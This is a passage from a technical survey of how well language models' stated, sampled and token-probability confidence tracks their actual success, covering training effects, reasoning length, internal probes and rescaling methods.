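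Training improved every figure, but confidence still didn't follow the evidence closely. When the evidence changed, Kimi's change in confidence differed from the change in its success rate by an average of 29 points. Li and colleagues don't report slopes, but the correlation between the two changes limits them. The slope from regressing change in confidence on change in success rate, multiplied by the slope from the reverse regression, equals the squared correlation. For Kimi after training, this product is 0.63² = 0.40, so at least one slope must be about 0.63 or lower. Some of the shortfall below 1 comes from estimating success with only ten answers.

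Kimi's results also show that calibration can improve with little change in sensitivity. Li and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which passes every confidence through the same fitted curve. This cut Kimi's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.142, but the change error fell only from 0.355 to 0.351. Stated confidence was no better, with a change error of 0.367.

The untrained models' confidence depended mostly on the amount of useful text in the prompt. On questions where each step depends on the one before, success stayed near zero until the prompt included the paragraph for the last step. With only the paragraphs for the first two steps, the untrained models' average confidence was 0.71 and the success rate was 0.06. After training, average confidence was 0.16. With the same prompt, only one of the four untrained models, Qwen3.5-9B, was overconfident on MuSiQue, and the other three were underconfident.

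How much the trained models learned about their own abilities is less clear. After training, the correlation between confidence and success on MuSiQue was only 0.22 to 0.26 among questions with the same kind of evidence. Most of the improvement probably came from recognising whether the last paragraph was there, and relatively little from recognising which questions a model would find hard. Li and colleagues also turned off the models' thinking and asked for only a final answer, so a model that reasons at length might behave differently.

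Full figures are given for one medical case, so a slope can be computed. In this case, a newborn has a bowel obstruction, and only a biopsy confirms that the cause is Hirschsprung disease. Across five versions of the case, Qwen3.5-9B's success rates were 20%, 40%, 40%, 100% and 100%.

| | Confidence in the five versions | Response slope |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96%, 99%, 99%, 100%, 100% | 0.04 |
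| After training | 50%, 47%, 51%, 97%, 97% | 0.68 |

One case shows how large the change can be, though the researchers picked it as an illustration and it can't stand for the rest. The trained confidence reflects that the biopsy is decisive, but it is still too high without the biopsy and barely differs between the version with 20% success and those with 40%.

### Confidence in single steps

A researcher can also ask for a separate confidence in each step. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, had models write their evidence as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m". They used 1,000 Japanese questions with two or three steps and had GPT-4.1 mark every statement against the dataset's evidence. The table gives the ECE of the confidence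 in individual statements.

| Confidence in each statement | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Share of ten samples that contain the statement | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Token probability | 0.095 | not available | not available |

Token probability did well here, unlike on final answers to maths problems. One possible reason is that the model writes these statements first, so no earlier reasoning has already determined their content.

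Confidence in single steps is most useful for finding right answers that rest on wrong facts. For example, one question is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. Kurosawa first won in 1951 and Tarantino in 1994, so a model that gives 1980 as Kurosawa's date still answers correctly. Earlier work by the same group found this kind of error in 31% of cases.

Ishii and colleagues tried to detect such answers by taking the lowest confidence among the statements. This gave an AUROC of 0.74 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.84 for Phi-4, compared with 0.59, 0.53 and 0.65 for confidence in the final answer. The lower scores are expected, because the final answer is correct in every case the method is meant to detect, and a good confidence estimate for it should be high.

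Asking for evidence also changed the confidence in the answer itself. The ECE of Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and that of GPT-4.1 mini's sampled confidence fell from 0.23 to 0.17. Phi-4's rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16.

Repeated samples can agree on a false statement. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong statements that appeared in all ten samples. In 49% of them, the model gave a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. In another 38%, it confused similar names or things of the same kind.

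### Differences between the tasks

Comparing tasks across these studies is risky because the models, prompts and measures differ. Kale's study keeps them the same across tasks, and both models had a lower ECE on trivia than on maths or logic. But GPT-5.4's AUROC was lowest on trivia, so its confidence was less useful there for telling right answers from wrong ones. The low ECE may reflect higher accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.10 on a task where it gets 80% right and 0.50 on one where it gets 40% right.

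Yang and colleagues also used one prompt for several tasks. The next table gives the Brier score of stated confidence before and after isotonic regression, which uses other questions to convert each confidence into a success rate without changing the order. A large drop means that the confidence had the wrong level, the wrong slope or both.

| Question set | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
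| GSM8K, school maths | 0.025, then 0.025 | 0.046, then 0.041 |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 0.019, then 0.022 | 0.098, then 0.082 |
| AIME, competition maths | 0.058, then 0.055 | 0.409, then 0.133 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.120, then 0.081 | 0.246, then 0.166 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 0.189, then 0.022 | 0.467, then 0.027 |

For gpt-oss-20b, the scale was about right on all three maths sets and badly wrong on the hard factual questions. A plausible explanation is that the prompt lets the model reason before it gives a number. It can try part of a maths problem and check whether the attempt is working, but reasoning can't recover a fact it never learned. Qwen3-8B had the same prompt, and its confidence was still unreliable on AIME, so being able to try the problem isn't enough. The model must also lower its confidence when an attempt fails or seems doubtful.

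The tasks also differ in how easy it is to see what makes a question hard. When a MuSiQue question lacks its last paragraph, a model can notice that a fact is missing, and 1,500 training examples were enough to make confidence respond to the gap. In a logic puzzle, an arrangement that breaks one rule looks much like one that satisfies them all. This could be why Claude's confidence rose after it had solved the puzzles, although the limit on reply length could also explain the rise.

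Much of the apparent difference may come from how widely success varies within each benchmark. On GSM8K, nearly every success rate is close to 1, so a model whose confidence never changes can still have almost no calibration error. On MuSiQue, one paragraph can raise the success rate from near zero to most of the way to 1, so the same fixed confidence would be badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an ECE of only 0.097 on the clean GSM8K problems, and its lack of sensitivity became obvious only when typing errors made it fail more often.

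## Why confidence moves too little or too much

Overconfidence and under-sensitivity can have different causes. A bias that adds the same number of points to every confidence makes the model more overconfident, but it doesn't change the slope until some confidences reach 100%. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting one question right and a 90% chance on another, and a bias adds 27 points to otherwise accurate confidences. Its confidence is 77% on the first question but is capped at 100% on the second. The 40-point difference shrinks to 23 points, and the response slope falls to 0.58. Most experiments on causes measured average confidence or ECE, so they explain the level of confidence better than the slope.

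### Copying how people write

When people write down how sure they are, they tend to use round numbers, and perhaps give a number only when they feel sure. A model that learns from such text would tend to state high round numbers whatever the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* mentions this kind of imitation as a possible cause of overconfidence, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models pick up the bias from human writing.

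The narrow range of the numbers fits this explanation, and so does a finding by Xu and colleagues. When they told models to answer as an expert, a layman or a member of some demographic group, the models' confidence followed stereotypes about those people. Yet a persona should have little effect on how a model judges its own chances of being right.

However, people in experiments don't behave like this. In Sun and colleagues' study, people were much less confident than GPT-4o at similar accuracy, and their confidence varied about four times as much. Xu and colleagues also found that models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. If models copy people, they must be copying what people write, not how people judge questions. A direct test would compare how often each number appears in models' confidence ratings with how often it appears in their training data.

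Imitation also can't explain why later training makes the problem worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The models stated a percentage for every option of multiple-choice questions. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruction-tuned versions in their normal chat format.

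### Why next-token training can calibrate sampled confidence

Base models do much better on sampled confidence, although nobody trains them for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measure how often a model's samples agree, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They call a model semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right as often as that answer's share of the samples implies.

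The explanation starts with the loss that a base model learns to reduce, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Take a group of questions on which 70% of a model's samples give the most common answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one, the average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model gave the most common answer 60% of the time instead, the loss would be

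−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

A poorly calibrated model could therefore reduce its loss with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that semantic calibration is perfect exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that training will make any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

The adjustment is easier for some questions than for others, because a model writes one token at a time. To give an answer less often, it must change the probabilities of its first words, which requires an internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed. The estimate doesn't have to identify the right answer. It is easy to form for the capital of France, but usually not for a maths problem that the model works through step by step, because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. The theory therefore predicts calibration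 for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason first or have had other kinds of training.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question in two maths sets (GSM8K and a harder one) and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. On the maths sets, the same models became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 answers was much lower than its accuracy.

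They also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of a model's final answers to GSM8K problems. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This is good evidence for the theory, though a correlation across five sizes of one model family can't rule out other differences between direct and step-by-step answers as the explanation.

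Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder maths set. Their confidence must therefore have fallen less than their accuracy from GSM8K to the harder set, so the response slope was below 1.

### Rewards for being right or sounding sure

The argument for semantic calibration depends on the logarithmic loss, and later training often replaces it. In one common method, the model earns a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, the answer to a problem is 6 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. Answering in those proportions earns an average reward of

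0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

whereas always answering 6 earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes agreement between samples towards 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. If the better answer to another problem has a 90% chance of being right, agreement there rises to 100% too. Sampled confidence is then the same on both problems, and the response slope is 0.

Real training doesn't go nearly this far, but experiments show an effect in the expected direction. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports that right-or-wrong rewards produced extremely overconfident models, while training on example answers gave much better calibration but smaller gains on the task. It measures confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision, and the reasoning before that token has usually already determined the decision.

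Preference training instead rewards the responses that people, or a model trained to predict their choices, prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that such reward models favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one that had also learned from example responses, and one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Only the third was badly calibrated, as the theory predicts, because pretraining and training on example responses both use the logarithmic loss.

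Stated confidence is a harder case, because a reward for right answers doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that right-or-wrong rewards can even go with lower stated confidence. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from another model's written reasoning, with Skywork-32B, which adds reinforcement learning on maths. On AIME problems, R1-Distill had an accuracy of 65.7% and an ECE of 0.240, while Skywork had an accuracy of 51.3% and an ECE of 0.183. If both models were overconfident at every level, mean confidence was about 90% for R1-Distill and 70% for Skywork. Such rewards may therefore raise token probabilities and agreement without raising stated confidence.

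### Information that the stated number leaves out

A model's internal activations can contain more information than its stated confidence about whether its answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Linear probes on the same models' activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence separated them at close to chance level.

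Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One probe predicted the model's success rate on a question, estimated from 50 answers, and the other predicted its stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but does not use this information when it states its confidence.

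The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. The activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also point in unrelated directions and still give correlated predictions, because different activations often carry the same information. When Miao and Ungar compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the cosine reached 0.26. Correlating the two probes' predictions across questions would be a more direct test. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model itself can use the information, since the researchers trained the probe on marked answers.

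When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the cosine in the second comparison fell sharply, to as low as −0.63, so the direction for high confidence partly opposed the direction for high accuracy. This could help explain why GPT-4o's confidence responded better to difficulty when Xu and colleagues asked for it separately from the answers, but nobody can inspect GPT-4o's activations to check.

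Other experiments suggest that stated confidence does draw on a real evaluation of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia and with reasoning switched off. They copied the activations from the line break after a high-confidence answer to the same position after a low-confidence answer. This raised the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap lowered it. The model had therefore computed its confidence by the end of the answer, before the point where it reports it. These activations also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did.

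Gemma's stated confidence was already fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The failures in the other studies came from smaller models, so how much information stated confidence omits may depend on model size or on the prompt. The findings are also compatible, since a stated number can reflect only part of what a model encodes about its chances of being correct.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, collected confident wrong answers, and replaced each with the right answer before asking for confidence again. They then studied the cases where confidence fell sharply, meaning that the model had been much more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections in their map of the network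 accounted for 74% to 79% of the bias towards high confidence, and most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. The same components recurred across three sets of questions. These results show where the inflation occurs only for this selected group of cases, and they don't show why training produced those components.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model can be more confident in an answer simply because the answer is presented as its own. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six models rated their confidence in the same answers twice, once with the answer in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". The effect varied widely between models.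 For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

The researchers had placed every option in the model's turn, including options the model would never have chosen. The result therefore shows the effect of a label, and a model might react differently to an answer it produced itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used real first answers. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered the same question again while seeing either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, rescaled to match the model's accuracy.

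When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence in it was almost exactly right in the second round. When the answer was visible, confidence was 21 points too high, although the model had learned nothing new. The model wasn't simply copying the visible answer. When researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one in a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the model changed that answer about 75% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 9% of the time.

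When a user asks a model how confident it is in an answer it has just given, that answer is always in the model's context, so this bias probably affects most confidence ratings that users ask for after an answer. The bias explains overconfidence directly, but it explains under-sensitivity only insofar as it pushes confidence against the top of the scale, as in the example with the 27-point bias.

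### Repeated samples that share a mistake

Sampled confidence avoids the problem of round numbers but relies on wrong answers differing from each other. The table shows how agreement changes when wrong answers are the same, assuming a very large number of samples.

| Success probability | Agreement if every wrong answer is different | Agreement if all wrong answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
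| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

If the wrong answers are all different, agreement falls as fast as success. If they are all the same, agreement rises again once success drops below 50%, so it is as high on a question the model nearly always gets wrong as on one it nearly always gets right. The model that counted 48 cookies instead of 96 would have high agreement on that wrong answer if it skipped the word "two" nearly every time.

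Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. For a question with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly drawn wrong samples match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if four wrong samples give the answers 3, 3, 3 and 12, C is 6/12 = 0.5. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. The weights were identical in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the increase. For Qwen3-32B, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA.

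The two modes failed on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data, by a median of 0.12. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples right, from 37% to 14% on average. So when a model reasons, agreement is misleading on fewer questions, but more misleading on those that remain. Althoubi didn't measure the net effect on the slope, which could be positive or negative.

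This is consistent with the finding by Welch and colleagues that agreement often ranked answers better when models reasoned first, because agreement can become a better signal on average and still fail on questions where all the samples repeat one mistake. Althoubi cites an earlier study that drew fifteen samples per question and tested a measure based on how much the answers varied. The measure detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but for errors that all the samples shared, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

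### The dispute over long reasoning

The studies of long reasoning appear to reach opposite conclusions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models that don't reason at length. They tested both groups on six sets of trivia, maths and other exam questions. The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The results tables give the same figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error. The conclusion still holds if one of the two is left out, since the count is then 27 of 30.

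*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning models become even more overconfident when they reason for longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* makes a similar argument about a small Llama model. Zeng and colleagues found better calibration on reasoning tasks and some deterioration on factual ones.

Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version trained on long written reasoning, so a fairly direct comparison is possible. Each cell lists the Qwen2.5 figure first and the R1-Distill figure second.

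| Question set | Study | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition maths | Zeng and colleagues | 10%, 66% | 0.75, 0.24 |
| LiveBench, logic puzzles | Zeng and colleagues | 43%, 73% | 0.47, 0.15 |
| GPQA, graduate science | Zeng and colleagues | 39%, 63% | 0.41, 0.22 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | Yoon and colleagues | 72%, 73% | 0.13, 0.04 |
| NonambigQA, factual questions | Yoon and colleagues | 52%, 49% | 0.30, 0.20 |
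| FreshQA, factual questions | Zeng and colleagues | 35%, 36% | 0.44, 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | Zeng and colleagues | 5%, 7% | 0.62, 0.70 |

The first three rows show large improvements, but accuracy also rose a lot, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence never changed. The trivia results are better evidence that reasoning improves confidence itself, because accuracy hardly changed there. Qwen2.5 stated a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than 80% of the trivia questions, while R1-Distill used a wider range.

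The results conflict only on factual questions, and part of that conflict may come from questions the models declined to answer. Zeng and colleagues calculated each model's ECE only on the questions it attempted. Across FreshQA and SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 declined 2,492 questions and R1-Distill declined 76. R1-Distill's ECE therefore includes many questions that Qwen2.5 declined, which were probably harder. Answering those questions with high confidence is still a fault, but it is different from becoming more confident on the same questions.

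Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their reasoning text went on, while other models showed no such trend. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the passages where the reasoning models explored alternatives and revised their work. Models without reasoning training became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of this style. The benefit therefore seems to come from checking and revising, and longer reasoning without them may help little.

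Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within a model, which they could do only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. More reasoning improved calibration on average across their question sets. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE got worse.

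Their strongest evidence for growing overconfidence is a pattern that even a perfectly calibrated model can show. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, confidence rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But if longer reasoning raises a calibrated model's success rate on a set of similar questions from 50% to 80%, and its confidence rises by the same amount, then its confidence also rises by 30 points on the questions it fails both times. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem, because it includes the questions that the models got right.

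*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trap questions, with prompts asking for anything from a direct answer to a full solution with checks. The paper proposes that the first few words commit the model to an answer, and that everything it writes afterwards makes that answer look better supported. In one example, the model gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and with a little reasoning.

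Overconfidence mostly fell with more reasoning. From no reasoning to the most reasoning, it dropped from 49 points to 25, as accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Mean confidence was near the ceiling throughout and rose only about 3 points, from 95% to 98%. Overconfidence did grow between brief and moderate reasoning, where accuracy fell from 73% to 65%, but with so few questions that drop could easily be chance. The paper's expected calibration error (ECE) values, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right if they cover the same responses, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to give a usable number.

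In these studies, longer reasoning usually improves calibration on problems that reasoning helps to solve. The evidence that it harms calibration comes mostly from questions that depend on stored facts, such as those in SimpleQA and the expert-confidence task used by Lacombe and colleagues. On such questions, more text can make an answer seem better supported without making it more likely to be right. Claude's rise in confidence after solving Kale's logic puzzles is a possible exception, but the limit on reply length makes that result hard to interpret.

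### Confidence that moves too much

Random error alone can produce a reliability slope below 1. A real overreaction to difficulty would show in the response slope, but few studies report both slopes.

Features of the reasoning text could cause such an overreaction. Zeng and colleagues found that models tended to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. This is partly sensible, since harder problems usually take longer to solve. But confidence would move too much if it fell more than accuracy did as solutions got longer, for instance because the model wrote out a routine check. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

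In one example, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as it reasoned about a history question. It gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", every time, but its confidence kept changing. Confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the reasoning, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out. Yoon and colleagues regard these changes as useful, and calibration did improve on average as the reasoning continued. But a model could end up with different confidence in the same answer just because it mentioned more alternatives in one attempt than in another.

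The clearest overreaction is to contradiction. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B also received advice from a second model, which the researchers had made up, along with that model's supposed accuracy. If the first model's confidence in its answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

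With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.63, a drop of 17 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount, which would be a drop of about 43 points in this example. Supporting advice changed it by only 1.10 times the ideal amount.

An average of ratios can be misleading, because a few cases where the ideal change is tiny can dominate it. The confidence levels at which the model switched answers are easier to interpret. By Bayes' rule, it should switch to the adviser's answer only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With advisers that were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, it should have switched only below those confidence levels, but it switched more often than not at any confidence below 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. An adviser that is right 50% of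 the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet the model often changed its answer in response to one.

When the model could see its first answer, its bias towards its own answers offset much of its overreaction to opposing advice. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still had about twice the ideal effect. But the model's final confidence was 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o showed the same two biases.

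Opposition doesn't always lower confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 policy debates, and each debater privately rated its chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, but both sides tended to rate their chances above 50%. A debater has a position to defend and sees its own arguments throughout, which may keep its confidence from falling in the same way as a visible first answer does.

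Overreaction to advice is a change in confidence on a single question after new information arrives. The response slope compares different questions at one moment, so neither quantity can be calculated from the other. Gemma was almost exactly calibrated when it saw neither advice nor its own answer, but it overreacted when an adviser disagreed.

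## Correcting confidence that has the wrong slope

In case A, the invented model's answers at 80%, 90% and 100% confidence are right 40%, 65% and 90% of the time. Simple arithmetic can fix that slope. It can't help in case C, where confidence is 95% on every answer and so doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator should therefore look at both the slope and AUROC before choosing a remedy. If confidence ranks answers well but has the wrong scale, rescaling is enough. If confidence hardly varies, the evaluator has to obtain it in another way or, with access to the model's weights, train the model.

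### Rescaling

Platt scaling replaces each confidence c with

ĉ = σ(a + b × ln(c / (1 − c))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The numbers a and b are the intercept and slope of the logistic slope test, so an evaluator who has run that test has already fitted the correction.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, the intercept is 0, and the model's confidence is 0.9. The odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, or ln 3, so the corrected odds are 3 to 1 and the corrected confidence is 0.75. The same correction turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.6 into 0.55. A slope of 2 instead moves confidences away from 0.5, turning 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.9 into 0.99.

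Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and has no intercept:

ĉ = σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 1/T and a = 0, so T = 2 gives the same results as the slope of 0.5. Without an intercept, no confidence can cross 50%. In Case A, answers given 80% confidence are right only 40% of the time, so no temperature can correct their confidence. The method for choosing T also matters. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* chooses the T between 0.1 and 100 with the lowest ECE. At T = 100, 90% confidence becomes 50.5%. On a task where the model is right half the time, that would bring ECE close to zero by making confidence almost constant.

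The linear fit avoids infinite log-odds when a model often states 100% confidence. In Case A, the line −1.6 + 2.5c converts each of the three confidence levels to the accuracy at that level, but it applies only within the range of confidence in the data.

Rescaling can't improve ranking within a task when b is positive, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. AUROC doesn't change, and a user who keeps only the most confident half of the answers keeps the same ones as before. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), where models judge whether one thing directly causes another, a higher temperature lowered the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B but left AUROC nearly unchanged. If the slope is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order, which turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60.

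A correction fitted on arithmetic may fail on multi-step questions because its only input is the model's confidence. It replaces 90% confidence with the share of answers given with 90% confidence that were right on arithmetic, whatever the task. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's averaged token probability was well calibrated on GSM8K but not on GSMHard, so a correction fitted on GSM8K would have changed very little and left nearly all of the error on GSMHard. On a multi-step question, the model may also lack a fact it needs. Arithmetic problems don't require such facts, so the correction doesn't account for their absence.

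*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that Platt scaling works on new questions of the same kind. Results on a different dataset are less predictable. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, three models learned to label messages as safe or unsafe. Isotonic regression, another form of rescaling, cut their average ECE from 0.113 to 0.046 on held-out messages from the dataset used to fit it. On a second dataset, the average fell from 0.153 to 0.085, but the three models' ECEs after rescaling were 0.128, 0.110 and 0.016.

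If the relationship between confidence and accuracy differs between groups of questions, each group needs its own correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes local Platt scaling, which fits a separate correction to each cluster of similar samples. Separate fits can change the order of answers from different groups, so they can improve AUROC on the pooled data even though the ranking within each group stays the same. Each group needs enough marked answers to estimate a slope.

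### When confidence hardly varies

In case C, rescaling can only replace one constant with another, so the evaluator needs a different source of confidence. The simplest is agreement between samples. On the GSM8K problems with typing errors, agreement among five answers ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than answer-token probability did, but it required four extra solutions per question.

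Another option is to have the model weigh alternative answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model that knows little about a question tends to accept whatever answer the prompt presents. In their method, DINCO, the model generates several alternatives and rates each one separately. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cⱼ the confidence in alternative j, the corrected confidence is

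c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wⱼcⱼ).

The weight wⱼ is low for an alternative that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. A separate language model judges this.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answer of 3 cookies and, in separate queries, 90% to 6 cookies and 20% to 12. These add up to 200%, so the corrected confidence is 90/200 = 45%. On an easier problem, the model gives 90% to its answer and 5% to each of two alternatives. These add up to 100%, so the confidence stays at 90%. The two answers had the same stated confidence but now differ by 45 points. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the agreement between samples.

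Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that DINCO had a lower ECE than the best competing method by an average of 0.077 on trivia, 0.092 on hard factual questions and 0.055 on biographies. It did better with ten calls to the model than agreement did with 100. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones when all of them had a stated confidence of 100%, so it added information that rescaling could not. They didn't test it on arithmetic. If a model misreads the cookie problem the same way every time, it may reject 6 as firmly as it accepts 3, and the correction would do nothing.

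Scored practice costs less per question. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model first plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions about common misconceptions. For a confidence of c, it scores

30 × log₂(4c) if it is right, and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it is wrong.

At 90% confidence, the model gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% therefore increases the expected score only if the model is right more than about 96% of the time. The researchers put a record of the game, including whether the model was overconfident, at the start of each later prompt and ask the model to think step by step.

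The table gives averages for four models on GSM8K, trivia and academic questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in ECE, largely because it made the models more accurate. If the models were overconfident throughout, adding the game record lowered mean confidence by about 4 points, from 94% to 90%. The practice therefore corrected the level of confidence a little and slightly worsened the ranking. Fang and colleagues report no evidence of a better slope. The gain carried over from questions about misconceptions to arithmetic. After the 50 calls for the game, the method adds only a longer prompt.

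Asking for confidence separately from the answer, as in answer-free estimation, is also cheap and made GPT-4o's confidence respond more to difficulty.

### Rewards that make honesty pay

Reinforcement learning can reward the confidence as well as the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = y − (c − y)²,

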